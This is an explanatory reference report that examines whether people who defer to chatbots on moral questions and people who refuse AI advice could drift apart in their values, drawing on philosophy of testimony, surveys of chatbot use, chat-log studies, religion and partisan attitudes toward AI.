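# Moral Divergence Between People Who Defer to AI Advice and People Who Refuse It

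## What the question is and where it came from

Some people now ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT moral questions and act on the answers. Others refuse to use AI at all, or refuse to use it for moral questions. If the two groups came to disagree more and more about right and wrong, a society could end up with communities that hold different values and pass them on to their children.

Two hypothetical people, Anna and Ben, have the same problem. Each has a mother in her eighties who has started to fall and forget her medicines, and who has always said she will not leave her house. Each could move her into a care home or give up most of their working life to look after her. Anna describes the situation to a chatbot, reads an answer that favours the care home, and starts phoning homes the next morning. Ben would never ask a chatbot. He talks to his sister and his priest, remembers what his father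 did for his grandmother, and takes his mother in.

Both may have chosen well, and one such pair of choices has no wider effect. Most people today resemble neither Anna nor Ben. The question becomes interesting if millions of people follow AI advice as Anna does and millions refuse it as Ben does, the advice leans the same way for everyone who follows it, and the two kinds of family slowly stop mixing.

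### Deferring and weighing reasons

Anna received moral advice, which is an answer to a question about what someone ought to do. If she had asked only what the home charges, the answer would have been factual. The advice may have contained a point she had missed, such as that her mother had made her wishes known before the falls began, and Anna may have thought it over and agreed. Or she may have gone along with the answer because the chatbot had given it. Only the second is deference, which means adopting a moral judgment because the adviser gave it, rather than because one weighed the reasons oneself.

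Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, take this distinction from philosophers who study testimony and illustrate it with two examples. In the first, a physicist tells a class that matter has more than four phases. The students have never checked this, but they believe it because the physicist seems to know. In the second, a friend with no special authority about bikes says that buying a certain mountain bike would be a terrible idea. The friend points out that the bike is for a flat, paved, five-mile ride to work, on which a downhill bike would be slow and uncomfortable, and the buyer sees that this is right. The buyer could have learned the same thing from someone untrustworthy.

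*Rage Against the Authority Machines*, by Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, gives an everyday version. One person can tell another that it is raining or point at the window. Either way the other person learns that it is raining, but in the first case the knowledge depends on trusting the speaker. If the speaker turns out to be a liar, the listener loses the reason to believe it.

Real cases are often mixed. Anna might be moved partly by the point about her mother's wishes and partly by her trust in the chatbot. Philosophers disagree about whether that still counts as deference or whether the adviser's word has to override everything else. This reference follows Landes and colleagues, who count it as deference when the adviser's word carries considerable weight. At the strong end of the scale is "AI Preemptionism", the term Lange (2025) uses in *Epistemic Deference to AI* for the view that the outputs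 of a sufficiently reliable AI system should replace a user's own reasons instead of adding to them. Lange ties this authority to demonstrated reliability, which is hard to show for a question like Anna's because there are no agreed correct answers about ageing parents to score a chatbot against.

Philosophers were uneasy about moral deference long before chatbots. It seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor said so. Landes and colleagues collect several objections to deference, including that it stunts a person's moral growth, that it is inauthentic, and that it deprives the community of what the person might have contributed to its moral thinking. Their own experiments tested whether people given a chatbot's advice defer to it or weigh reasons, and found mostly deference. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai add the risk of "moral deskilling",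 the loss of moral abilities through lack of practice. They also note that people who followed advice without understanding it will be back where they started once they can no longer consult the adviser.

The distinction also matters for the question of a split. Suppose Anna and Ben argue. If a reason convinced Anna, she can repeat it, and Ben may find it a good one. If she deferred, she can only say that the chatbot favoured the care home, which gives Ben no reason to agree. Deference therefore makes a gap harder to close by argument when people trust different authorities. It also makes the gap less stable, because judgments based on deference can change whenever the company behind the chatbot releases a new version.

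Ben may also be deferring, but to his priest. His church is an anchor, a source of moral authority that keeps a group's judgments from shifting. In this report, "deferrers" are people who defer to AI on moral questions, though the term doesn't imply that everyone else thinks for themselves.

### Refusing, and merely not using

Ben has decided to refuse AI advice. Most surveys of AI use count people like him together with people who don't use AI but never decided against it, so the two groups are easy to confuse.

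Satchell and Dourish's *Beyond The User* (2009), a paper on how people relate to computers, distinguishes six forms of non-use: lagging adoption, active resistance, disenchantment, disenfranchisement, displacement and disinterest. Refusal here corresponds to active resistance, a considered effort to keep a technology out. It differs from lagging adoption, where someone has not got round to using the technology yet, and from disenfranchisement, where money, geography or disability prevents them from using it. People can also resist selectively, avoiding a technology at particular moments for the sake of some other part of their lives. Someone who uses a chatbot for spreadsheets all day but would never ask it about their mother therefore counts as a refuser here.

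Displacement is the awkward category. Satchell and Dourish describe villages where one person owns a telephone and relays messages for the others, who benefit from the phone without using it themselves. Similarly, if Ben's sister asks a chatbot about their mother and passes on the answer as her own view, Ben has received AI advice without knowing it.

The number of people who count as refusing AI depends on the definition. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, in which 51% said they never use chatbots. This group is broader than people who refuse AI. Among the non-users, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% concern about their personal information, 45% distrust of the answers' accuracy, and 29% not knowing how to use a chatbot. People could give several reasons. The only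 other reason offered was fear of being judged by others. The list did not include a moral or political objection to AI, so the survey does not show how many people hold one.

Italian data show a similar pattern. In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults. Of these, 373 had not used a chatbot in the past year, and about 40% cited lack of competence as a key obstacle. The respondents had volunteered, mostly through social media and news sites, so the proportions may not hold for Italy as a whole. Savoldi and colleagues describe a "willingness divide", a difference in attitude and readiness that remains once nearly everyone has a connection and a device. This is closer to refusal than the older idea of a gap in access, but it still groups people who are indifferent to chatbots with people who oppose them.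 Indifferent people may well start using a chatbot when it is built into something they already own, whereas refusers have a reason not to use one and might teach that reason to their children.

### Divergence and polarization

In this reference, divergence means that the average moral judgments of two groups grow further apart over time. Polarization means that opinion within one population moves towards opposed camps, which are often hostile to each other. Either can happen without the other. Anna's and Ben's descendants could stay on excellent terms while one family comes to see caring for parents at home as a duty and the other as one option among several. A country could also polarize bitterly over immigration for reasons unrelated to AI advice, with deferrers and refusers spread evenly across both camps.

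The word "growing" also matters, because disagreement about morality between chatbot users and non-users in a single survey doesn't show that their views have moved apart. The two groups were different people to begin with. In the data from Gottfried and colleagues, 77% of Americans aged 65 and over never use chatbots, compared with 34% of those under 30. Older and younger people would disagree about many moral questions even if chatbots didn't exist. A difference that existed before anyone made a choice about AI is a selection effect, and it is the first thing to rule out.

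### The opt-out problem

The worry is older than chatbots. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu discussed "moral bioenhancement", the use of drugs, implants or genetic changes to make people behave better. They wanted it as a protection against catastrophe. But the people who most need the treatment are the least likely to volunteer for it, as Gibson (2020) summarises the problem in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, and Persson and Savulescu concluded that it would have to be compulsory. Sparrow (2014), a critic of the whole project, agreed about the difficulty in *Egalitarianism and moral bioenhancement* and said the holdouts would be people already suspicious of the government or hostile to the majority culture.

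Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* raised the same idea in October 2024, with AI in place of the drugs. The essay, by the chief executive of Anthropic, is about what powerful AI could achieve if things go well. In the part about poverty, while asking who will actually receive the benefits, Amodei raises "the opt-out problem". Some people will refuse these benefits, as the anti-vaccine movement refuses vaccines. The danger is a feedback loop in which those least able to make good decisions refuse the technologies that would help them decide better. Everyone else's decisions improve while theirs do not, which leaves them even worse placed to judge the next offer. The gap keeps widening and could end in a "dystopian underclass". Amodei mentions that some researchers expect this to undermine democracy.

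Amodei has no full solution. He thinks coercion would be wrong, which leaves improving people's understanding of science, perhaps with help from AI. He finds some hope in history, where movements against technology have been "more bark than bite" because most people end up adopting a new technology when the choice is an individual one. The technologies that opposition did hold back, such as nuclear power, depended on collective political decisions. Amodei therefore suspects that opting out will fade over time. Asking a chatbot about one's mother is an individual choice, so on this reasoning people like Ben should become rarer.

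Amodei was writing about AI's benefits in general, with medicine foremost. Extending his argument to moral advice assumes that the advice is good. The same assumption is fair for a vaccine, since trials can show whether it prevents the disease. If the moral advice is poor, or even just slanted, the loop still widens the gap, but the people who defer go wrong while those who refuse avoid the error.

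It is also not obvious who could settle which it is. Sparrow raises this problem for moral bioenhancement, asking who gets to choose what being more moral consists in. Sparrow grants that nearly everyone condemns murder and torture, but argues that cultures rank virtues differently and that a stronger general altruism might make it harder for people to meet their special obligations to their own families. Ben could make the same point about family obligations in the care home case. Sparrow also foresees people who count as morally better claiming a larger say in how everyone lives.

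The closing pages of Amodei's essay suggest why it does not dwell on this. Amodei argues there that basic intuitions about fairness, cooperation and autonomy tend to bring people to the same side eventually, though he concedes that not everyone will share the values in his vision. On this view, people who refuse AI advice are moving toward the same values as everyone else, but are further behind. A lasting split would require the two groups to move toward different values.

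How one pictures the refusers also matters. Amodei's examples are the anti-vaccine movement and the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machine looms in the nineteenth century. But Satchell and Dourish, following the historian E. P. Thompson, point out that the Luddites objected to what the new free market was doing to their prices and way of life, not to machinery as such. *We should all be Luddites*, a commentary from the US think tank Brookings, holds them up as a model for the present, as people who would not let companies alone dictate how a new technology enters society. Refusers of this kind have thought about the matter and may be good at making decisions, so more information about science might not win them over.

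Others have asked whether values could become permanently fixed, which is the long-run form of the worry. They include the AI researchers Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano and the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill.

### What a lasting split would need

None of this shows that a split is under way. A lasting split would require five things to be true together.

1. The two groups are distinct and sizeable. If nearly everyone asks a chatbot about some moral questions and a friend about others, there is a spectrum of habits and no pair of groups to come apart.
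2. AI advice changes moral judgments durably. A shift that fades within a week does not add up to anything, however many people experience it.
3. The advice pulls deferrers in a shared direction that refusers do not follow. Chatbots that hand all users their own opinions back would leave the deferrers' average where it was. And if refusers pick up the same new views from television or from their colleagues, both groups move and the distance between them stays the same.
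4. Contact between the groups is too weak to close the gap. Gibson suggests that moral behaviour spreads through a population somewhat as infections do, so that enhancing enough people would improve the conduct of the rest. If moral judgments spread like that, Ben's views will follow Anna's, or hers his, as long as they keep meeting.
5. Something keeps the groups apart across generations. Ben's daughter may get a chatbot at thirteen. Only if families, schools or other institutions pass on both the refusal and the judgments that go with it do the refusers become a value community, a group that reproduces its own morality.

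This reference uses the breakdown as an analytic tool, and each later step tests part of it. Its main use is to keep evidence for one condition from being mistaken for evidence for the whole. For example, an experiment in which a chatbot shifts people's answers is evidence about the second condition but not the fifth. The breakdown also helps identify cases where only some of the conditions hold. If the first three hold but the two groups still have plenty of contact, the gap should open and then level off. If the first four hold but the differences aren't passed on to the next generation, the gap should disappear with the generation that opened it.

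All five conditions have to hold at once. If each had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all five would be about 17%. The true chance could be well above that, because the fourth condition makes the fifth more likely. Groups that seldom meet will find it easier to raise their children apart.

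## Counting who defers to AI on moral questions and who refuses

A lasting split needs two distinct groups of some size, and no survey counts either group directly. National surveys ask whether people use chatbots, and some ask whether people use them for personal advice. To count as deferring, a person must also have asked a moral question and acted on the answer without weighing the reasons, as Anna did with her question about her mother. Each condition narrows the group, so fewer people defer on moral questions than use chatbots for personal advice.

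### From using a chatbot to deferring to it

Britain has the most useful figures for the early stages. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) cites a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC in which 58% of the public had used a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) and 35% used one at least weekly. The best figure for personal advice comes from an Opinium poll of 2,000 British adults, which the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, released on 22 October 2026. According to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* (2026), 21% of those polled use chatbots for personal guidance, as do 42% of Generation Z adults.

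From there on the numbers in the table are guesses.

| Out of 100 British adults | Number | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Have used a chatbot | 58 | Measured (Ipsos for the BBC, 2026) |
| Use one at least weekly | 35 | Measured (same survey) |
| Use one for personal guidance | 21 | Measured (Opinium, October 2026) |
| Ask it moral questions | about 10 | Assumed: half of the 21 |
| Defer to its answers | about 5 | Assumed: half of the 10 |

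In experiments by Landes and colleagues, most people given a chatbot's advice deferred to it, which would support a higher share in the last row. But someone asking about their own mother has more reason to think the answer over, which would support a lower one. About 1 adult in 100 would defer if both assumed shares were a quarter, and about 12 in 100 if both were three quarters. Deferrers are therefore probably a small minority for now, but the range is too wide to say how small.

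Opinium's figure of 21 in 100 is also less precise than it looks, because "personal guidance" could mean how to ask for a pay rise or whether to leave a marriage. Other surveys worded the question differently and got different answers. In December 2025, Enock and Margetts asked 2,002 UK adults about "personal and emotional support", such as talking through relationship problems or getting help with important decisions. Of those who used chatbots at least weekly, 31% used them for this. If that share holds for the 35% of the public who are weekly users, they make up about 11 adults in 100, half of Opinium's figure, although this leaves out people who use chatbots less often. If anything, the sample probably overstates use, since 59% had a degree and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good.

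Ipsos' *Public opinion towards AI*, an older British survey from July 2025, found that 18% of 2,189 online adults aged 16 to 75 had ever used AI for advice about personal problems. Only 7% had asked for advice about romance, and 9% had used it as they would a therapist or counsellor. The rise to 21% in the newer survey fifteen months later may be real growth, or it may come from the different wording and age range.

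American figures are lower, but they measure something narrower: use of chatbots for emotional support, which is different from seeking advice about what to do. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the full report of the Pew survey, reports that about a quarter of adults used chatbots daily and 10% used them for emotional support. Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

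Enock and Margetts came closest to asking about morality with an item about "deep and meaningful conversations", which a quarter of weekly users had with a chatbot at least occasionally. The question's examples included exchanging thoughts about religion and morality, but also discussing politics or music, so the figure includes people who never discussed a moral question.

In the Opinium poll, 54% of those who used AI for personal advice found it more helpful than family and friends, and another 30% found the two equally helpful. This suggests they may be inclined to defer to it, though people can find advice helpful because it gives them reasons. But people seem to trust chatbots least on personal relationships, the area closest to moral advice. Enock and Margetts found that 38% trusted chatbots at least somewhat on relationships, against 63% to 70% on subjects such as health, elections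 and legal matters.

### What people ask for when they ask

Chat logs get around some of these problems, because they contain the questions themselves. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied what they call oracle use, in which people treat a chatbot as an authority on subjective personal questions. They distinguish four tasks. In each, the user can ask the chatbot for the verdict or ask for help in reaching one, which gives eight roles. Anna could have asked for any of these:

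| Task | Oracle role | Non-oracle role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Is my mother refusing out of pride?" | Contextualizer: "What might explain why she refuses?" |
| Judging | Evaluator: "Would it be selfish to move her into a home?" | Deliberator: "How might different people see this?" |
| Choosing | Decision-maker: "Should I choose the home?" | Strategist: "What are my options?" |
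| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write to my brother and tell him." | Editor: "Here is my message. Make it kinder." |

The Evaluator role is the closest to moral advice, but the fit is loose because Cheng and colleagues also include predictions about the future in it. The Decision-maker role covers Anna's choice, but it also covers a request to plan someone's evening.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, an AI model, sorted the questions, and its labels agreed substantially with those of two human experts (kappa above 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). WildChat holds conversations with ChatGPT models from February 2023 to May 2024. Filtering out plainly impersonal requests left 60,376 prompts. ThoughtTrace has 8,526 prompts from 1,058 people in 2026. Only 18% of the filtered WildChat prompts and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts fitted any of the eight roles. Most of the rest were requests such as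 factual queries and creative writing.

In both collections, more than 90% of the prompts about understanding or judging fell into the oracle roles, where the user wanted a verdict. Questions about choosing an action were more evenly divided. Users asked the chatbot to choose in 44% of them in one collection and 45% in the other.

This is weaker evidence of deference than it seems. People also ask their friends "Was I being unreasonable?", and they don't always accept the answer. To see how differently people treat AI, Cheng and colleagues had 520 Americans discuss an upcoming decision of their own with a partner. Every partner was an AI model, but some participants believed they were talking to another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI asked for a verdict in 20.0% of their messages, compared with 11.1% for the others. The models playing humans may also have behaved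 differently, so beliefs about the partner might not explain the whole gap. But because people also asked supposed humans for verdicts, some of what looks like deference in the logs is evidently just how people talk.

Cheng and colleagues also obtained the complete chat histories of 52 Americans from December 2022 to August 2026, containing 140,834 messages. The share of oracle requests rose steadily over the period (its correlation with time was 0.80, where 1 would mean a perfectly steady rise). The significant increases were in the Decision-maker role, where people ask a chatbot to decide things, and the Interpreter role, where they ask it to explain other people. It is less clear whether people increasingly ask chatbots what is right. These Evaluator requests grew as a share of personal questions in WildChat, but the growth was no longer statistically significant when measured as a share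 of all prompts.

The donors were also unusual. Of the 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified because they regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and had more than 50 conversations. Of those, 52 completed the study. Their chat histories can show how committed users' habits change, but not how common such users are.

The most useful finding for survey designers is that the donors misjudged their own habits. Before seeing their data, they ranked the roles by how often they used them. They ranked decision-maker fourth, but it was the most common role in their logs. Deliberator, which means asking for considerations and perspectives, ranked second but was second to last in the logs. Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their most frequent role. On seeing the results, 35 expressed surprise, and 19 said they intended to rely on AI less in this way.

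Self-reports will therefore tend to understate deference. People probably remember whether they have ever asked a chatbot about their marriage, so the 21% may be about right for the share who ask. But if they were also asked whether they had thought the answer through, they would overstate how carefully they had done so.

The number of people who defer also depends partly on the design of the chatbots that companies release. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed a three-week study in which 1,015 Americans talked to a chatbot that affirmed them, one that contradicted them or one that did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4% and 5.5% of messages to the first two chatbots and 4.4% of messages to the third, a small difference.

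### Religion and moral advice from AI

OpenAI found that ChatGPT receives 70 million requests about religion a week, according to The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly; most are about Islam* (2026). Between September 2025 and September 2026, about 45% concerned Islam and 34% Christianity. Each week, 22 million were about studying religious texts, 16 million about practices and holidays, and a similar number about beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance.

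Only the last group comes near moral advice, and it includes many questions about doctrine. It is also a tiny share of what people ask. UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts traffic in mid-2025 at more than 2.5 billion messages a day, which would mean that about one message in 250 concerns religion and roughly one in 1,100 concerns beliefs and guidance. These are rough upper estimates, because the two counts may use different units and traffic has probably grown since. Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, also points out that OpenAI's report does not make clear how the company recognises and counts questions about minority faiths.

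The millions of religious questions people ask chatbots each week don't fit the common picture that secular people ask chatbots while religious people, like Ben, ask their priest. Some religious authorities do resist this use of AI. Pope Leo XIV has warned against relying on AI as an oracle, and an AI "priest" on the website Catholic.com lost its clerical title within two days of its launch after a backlash. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, mentions both cases but reports that ordinary believers behave quite differently.

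Zheng and colleagues surveyed 695 American adults, 348 in March 2025 and 347 in September 2025. Both samples came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and were balanced for sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. The main question was "How often do you seek moral advice from an AI chatbot?", with answers from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). This is the only survey discussed here with a question explicitly about moral advice. The researchers measured religion by asking people how religious they considered themselves and how often they prayed and attended services.

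More religious people sought moral advice from chatbots more often. In the two studies, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.27 for self-described religiosity, and 0.31 and 0.33 for prayer and attendance. Religious practice therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often people ask. The link held after Zheng and colleagues adjusted for age, education, income, social status and political orientation. In each study, people who scored one point higher on the seven-point scale of religious practice scored about 0.3 points higher on the scale for asking a chatbot.

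Religious people seem to ask AI for moral advice more often mainly because they seek more moral advice in general. Zheng and colleagues asked participants how often they sought it from 13 sources other than AI, religious sources and themselves, and religious people consulted these more often too. When the model included this habit and two other factors, the direct link between religious practice and asking AI fell from 0.32 to 0.03 in the first study, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the second, it fell from 0.36 to 0.11. Religious people were also somewhat more inclined to see chatbots as trusted authorities on morality, which accounted for a smaller part of the link.

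Religious participants were more likely to believe in objective moral truths, but that belief did not help explain why they asked chatbots. They also placed more value on deferring to authority, but this did not improve the explanation once the model included how often they sought advice in general.

Zheng and colleagues measured everything at one moment, so they cannot show that religious practice makes people ask AI. Some people also choose high numbers on any question that begins "how often", which would make prayer, asking friends and asking chatbots appear related. The researchers also did not adjust for how much people use AI in general. The Christian Post mentions research by the Barna Group, a polling firm, suggesting that practising Christians use AI more than most Americans at work and at home. If so, some of the link may reflect general AI use rather than morality.

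Zheng and colleagues also stress that seeking advice is different from following it. Their explanation may even be a reason to expect less deference, since someone who asks a sister, a pastor and a chatbot will often get three different answers and have to choose between them. Someone who asks only a chatbot has nothing to compare its answer with. The people who defer most could therefore be those who ask few sources, whether or not they are religious.

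The finding means that a split between deferrers and refusers would not simply follow religious lines. If refusers were mostly religious, they could pass on refusal with their other values through the churches, schools and youth groups they already had. But if churchgoers are among the keenest users, congregations will contain both deferrers and refusers. The same person may hear one view of euthanasia in church and another from a chatbot, and the church then has to keep its members' views steady against the chatbot's influence. These figures suggest that someone like Ben, who consults both his sister and his priest, is more likely than average to ask a chatbot as well.

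A correlation of 0.3 is still compatible with many religious refusers, and a small, strict community that avoids AI would hardly show up in a sample of 695 people recruited online. The results also may not extend beyond Christianity, since each study included only four Muslims and four Jews.

### Who refuses

The highest available figure for refusal is the 51% of American adults who never use a chatbot, but it combines people like Ben with people who are uninterested or feel unable to use one. In the Pew survey, 55% of non-users gave not knowing how as a major or minor reason for not using chatbots.

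Gottfried and colleagues asked non-users how likely they were to use a chatbot in the next 12 months. Only 5% thought it very or extremely likely and 16% somewhat likely, while 40% said not at all likely. That 40% is about 20 in every 100 American adults. It should include most refusers who avoid chatbots altogether, but also many people who are simply indifferent. If between a quarter and three quarters of this group had decided against AI for a reason, there would be 5 to 15 complete refusers per 100 adults, but no data support that assumption.

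That leaves out selective refusers, who use chatbots for other things but choose not to ask them moral questions. In June 2026, Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 UK adults for King's College London and Responsible AI UK, a research programme. According to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 42% deliberately limit how much AI they use, a group that may include some selective refusers.

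The 42% figure is better than a count of non-users because limiting use is a choice. But the most common reasons were data privacy, security and compliance (29%) and a preference for current ways of working (22%). Someone who keeps client files out of ChatGPT at work but asks it about a dying parent at home would be in the 42% and could also defer to its advice. The two groups overlap in this survey because it measured how much people used AI, not what kinds of questions they asked it.

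The age pattern also does not fit a division into two camps. Generation Z was more likely than older generations to use AI regularly, but also to limit its use and to see more risks than benefits. Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues (2026) add in the survey report, *AI*, that these young people are overwhelmingly confident in their ability to use AI. Kate Devlin says that public attitudes do not divide into clear "pro" and "anti" positions, and that many people hold both at once. So far, the evidence supports a spectrum better than two distinct populations, and a large part of the population could still move in either direction.

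The group of people who do not use AI may become less mixed. The share of Americans who use ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in a year, while the share of UK adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. As indifferent people start using chatbots, the remaining non-users will increasingly be people who have a reason not to use them. The proportion of refusers among non-users could therefore grow even as the group shrinks, and a survey that reported only the total number of non-users would not show this. Party differences could speed up the change, and so could more people coming to see AI use as immoral.

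### Advice that arrives second-hand

Even a perfect count of people who type questions into a chatbot would miss those who get its answers from someone else, as Ben might from his sister or his priest. OpenAI's report describes faith leaders using AI to support their teaching, and 13% of the messages about Christianity concerned worship, sermons or church practices. Parishioners who have never used a chatbot may therefore hear sermons written partly with one.

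Search engines expose many more people to AI answers. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were unsure whether they did. Since only 49% use chatbots, at least 11% read AI answers without using a chatbot. Most searches are probably factual, so this is weak exposure to moral advice, but a search for "is it wrong to put a parent in a care home" can produce a summary. In the Deltapoll survey, 70% of UK adults thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to.

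People who refuse AI advice still hear it second-hand, so the two groups differ less than their labels suggest. If chatbots favour care homes and half of Ben's relatives ask a chatbot, Ben will repeatedly hear the case for care homes from people he trusts, even if he never asks one himself. A comparison of users with non-users would then show little difference, even if AI advice had changed what both groups think.

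Existing methods could produce better counts. Researchers could put Zheng and colleagues' question about moral advice into a national survey unchanged. They could then ask people who answer "never" whether they have decided against consulting AI or have not thought of it, and ask everyone whether a friend, relative or minister has passed on an AI's answer. To measure deference itself, they could ask a subsample to donate their chat histories, as the 52 Americans did, and to describe what they did after the last moral question in the log and what they would have done if the AI had given the opposite answer.

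## Checking whether use or refusal of AI has become a group identity

The number of people who refuse AI does not show whether they form a group. Refusers who are scattered through the same families and offices as everyone else may only share a habit. They would become a group if refusal became part of how they saw themselves and each other, for example as part of being a good Democrat or a serious artist. Ben would then have a reason to refuse that had nothing to do with his mother, and his friends would notice if he gave in.

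### How a technology choice becomes a badge

Using or refusing a technology becomes a group identity in four steps. First, leaders on one side of an existing divide come out for or against the technology. Second, people begin to see who uses it and who refuses. Third, those without a strong view copy their own side. Finally, people come to treat the choice as a sign of loyalty, and they see anyone who changes their mind as disloyal.

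In the United States, Covid-19 went through all four in under two years. On 3 April 2020, President Trump announced official advice to wear masks and said he did not expect to wear one himself. Wearing a mask is a highly visible choice. By June, 76% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans told Pew that they wore one in shops all or most of the time. By August the gap had narrowed to 92% against 76%, probably in part because more shops and states required masks. The gap was wider for vaccination, which left more room for choice. In September 2021, the health research organisation KFF found that 90% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans had received at least one dose. KFF also found that party predicted vaccination better than age, race, education or insurance did.

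*Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (Pink et al., 2021) isolated the effect of copying. Unvaccinated Republicans who saw Republican politicians endorse the vaccine reported intentions to get it about 7% higher than those who saw Democrats endorse it. By August 2021, loyalty to the group's choice was strong enough that even its own leader had trouble reversing it. When Trump recommended the vaccines at a rally in Alabama that month, part of the crowd booed.

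Moral opposition to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), by contrast, faded among the public. In 1969, a Harris poll found that most Americans thought "test-tube babies" were against God's will. In 1978, the year the first one was born, more than half said they would use the procedure if they could not have a child otherwise. By 2024, 70% told Pew that access to IVF was a good thing and 8% called it a bad thing. This happened even though churches had backed the early objection and the Catholic Church still teaches it. One likely reason is that IVF happens in private and produces ordinary children, so it gave people little to display.

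Asking a chatbot for advice about one's mother is private, so strangers can't tell who does it and who refuses. Refusal is easier to see in creative work and in offices. The Washington Post's *The people who refuse to use AI* describes designers who put "not by AI" badges on their work and an Oakland music venue that stopped accepting flyers made with AI. A Chicago software engineer in the same article worries that people who admit to using no AI at work look like Luddites. If using or refusing AI does become a group identity, it will probably start with disputes over pictures and jobs, and refusing moral advice from AI would later become part of that identity.

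### The parties have split over AI, but not over using it

In the United States, political party is the obvious group identity that views on AI could become tied to, and politicians have begun to take sides. The Washington Times (2026) links a widening gap in opinion to a new administration that favours deregulation and AI infrastructure.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which surveyed 5,154 US adults in July and August 2026, provides the clearest sign that voters have followed. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By summer 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, while overall confidence had barely changed. The respondents came from an online panel filled by quotas instead of random selection, so the exact levels are uncertain,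 but a 23-point swing between the parties is hard to attribute to sampling.

A swap like this looks like people copying their own side. It happened in under two years, during which a new president took office but AI did not get better for Republicans and worse for Democrats. Opinions that flip with an election can flip back after the next one, which makes them a poor basis for a value community. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a similar reversal in confidence that the government can regulate AI, and that confidence plainly depends on who is governing.

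The partisan gap in reputation also varies by AI company. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). Anthropic, which had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, had a gap of 1 point. Party identity might therefore become tied to which chatbot people use, which would divide people who defer to AI without involving those who refuse it.

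The parties remain fairly close on policy. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, found a much wider gap, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thinking the government had done too little to regulate AI. The wording probably explains much of the difference between the surveys, since saying that the government has done too little also criticizes a Republican administration.

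The parties' current positions on AI are also recent. Pew's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) shows that Republicans were the more worried party from 2021 until mid-2025, when the two parties were about even, with 50% and 51% more concerned than excited. Yet PsyPost's *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that liberal-leaning newspapers were already covering AI more negatively than conservative ones, largely because of concern about racial and gender bias. Voters' views evidently did not follow the newspapers' coverage at that time.

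Democrats and Republicans use AI at almost the same rate. Gottfried and colleagues found that 50% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans used chatbots in February 2026. In Annenberg's summer survey, 20% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans had not used AI in the past month. Among independents, the share was 33%. That group had only 157 people and included those who gave no party, but if anything the result links non-use to staying out of party politics.

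*The Politics of AI*, a working paper based on Gallup data, found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The gap is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for education, and it reverses when occupation and industry are added. By contrast, party predicted vaccination better than education did. These AI figures cover use of any kind, so they could hide a party gap in asking for moral advice.

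Opinions of AI differ more by use than by party. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of non-users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Among Democrats the figure was 41%, and among Republicans 36%. The gap between users and non-users might be the beginning of an identity, but it could also exist because people generally don't use products they dislike. A better test is whether users and non-users take opposite sides in a public dispute about AI. They did not on new data centres, which 64% of non-users and 60% of heavy users opposed building nearby. Opposition had also risen since the spring, by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

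### When an objection becomes moral

People could also become more firmly opposed to using AI without a political party's influence. Psychologists use the term moralization for the process by which people come to see a preference as a matter of right and wrong. If chatbots make fewer mistakes, people who avoid them because of those mistakes have a reason to reconsider, but people who think using them is morally wrong do not.

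In his introduction to *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), an essay by his doctoral student Oldemburgo de Mello, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht argues that attitudes toward AI have shifted from preferences to judgments of good and evil. He describes a typical refuser who first complains about AI's water use. When shown that this argument is weak, the refuser moves on to factual errors and then to the value of thinking for oneself. Inzlicht concludes that the feeling came first and the refuser then found reasons to fit it.

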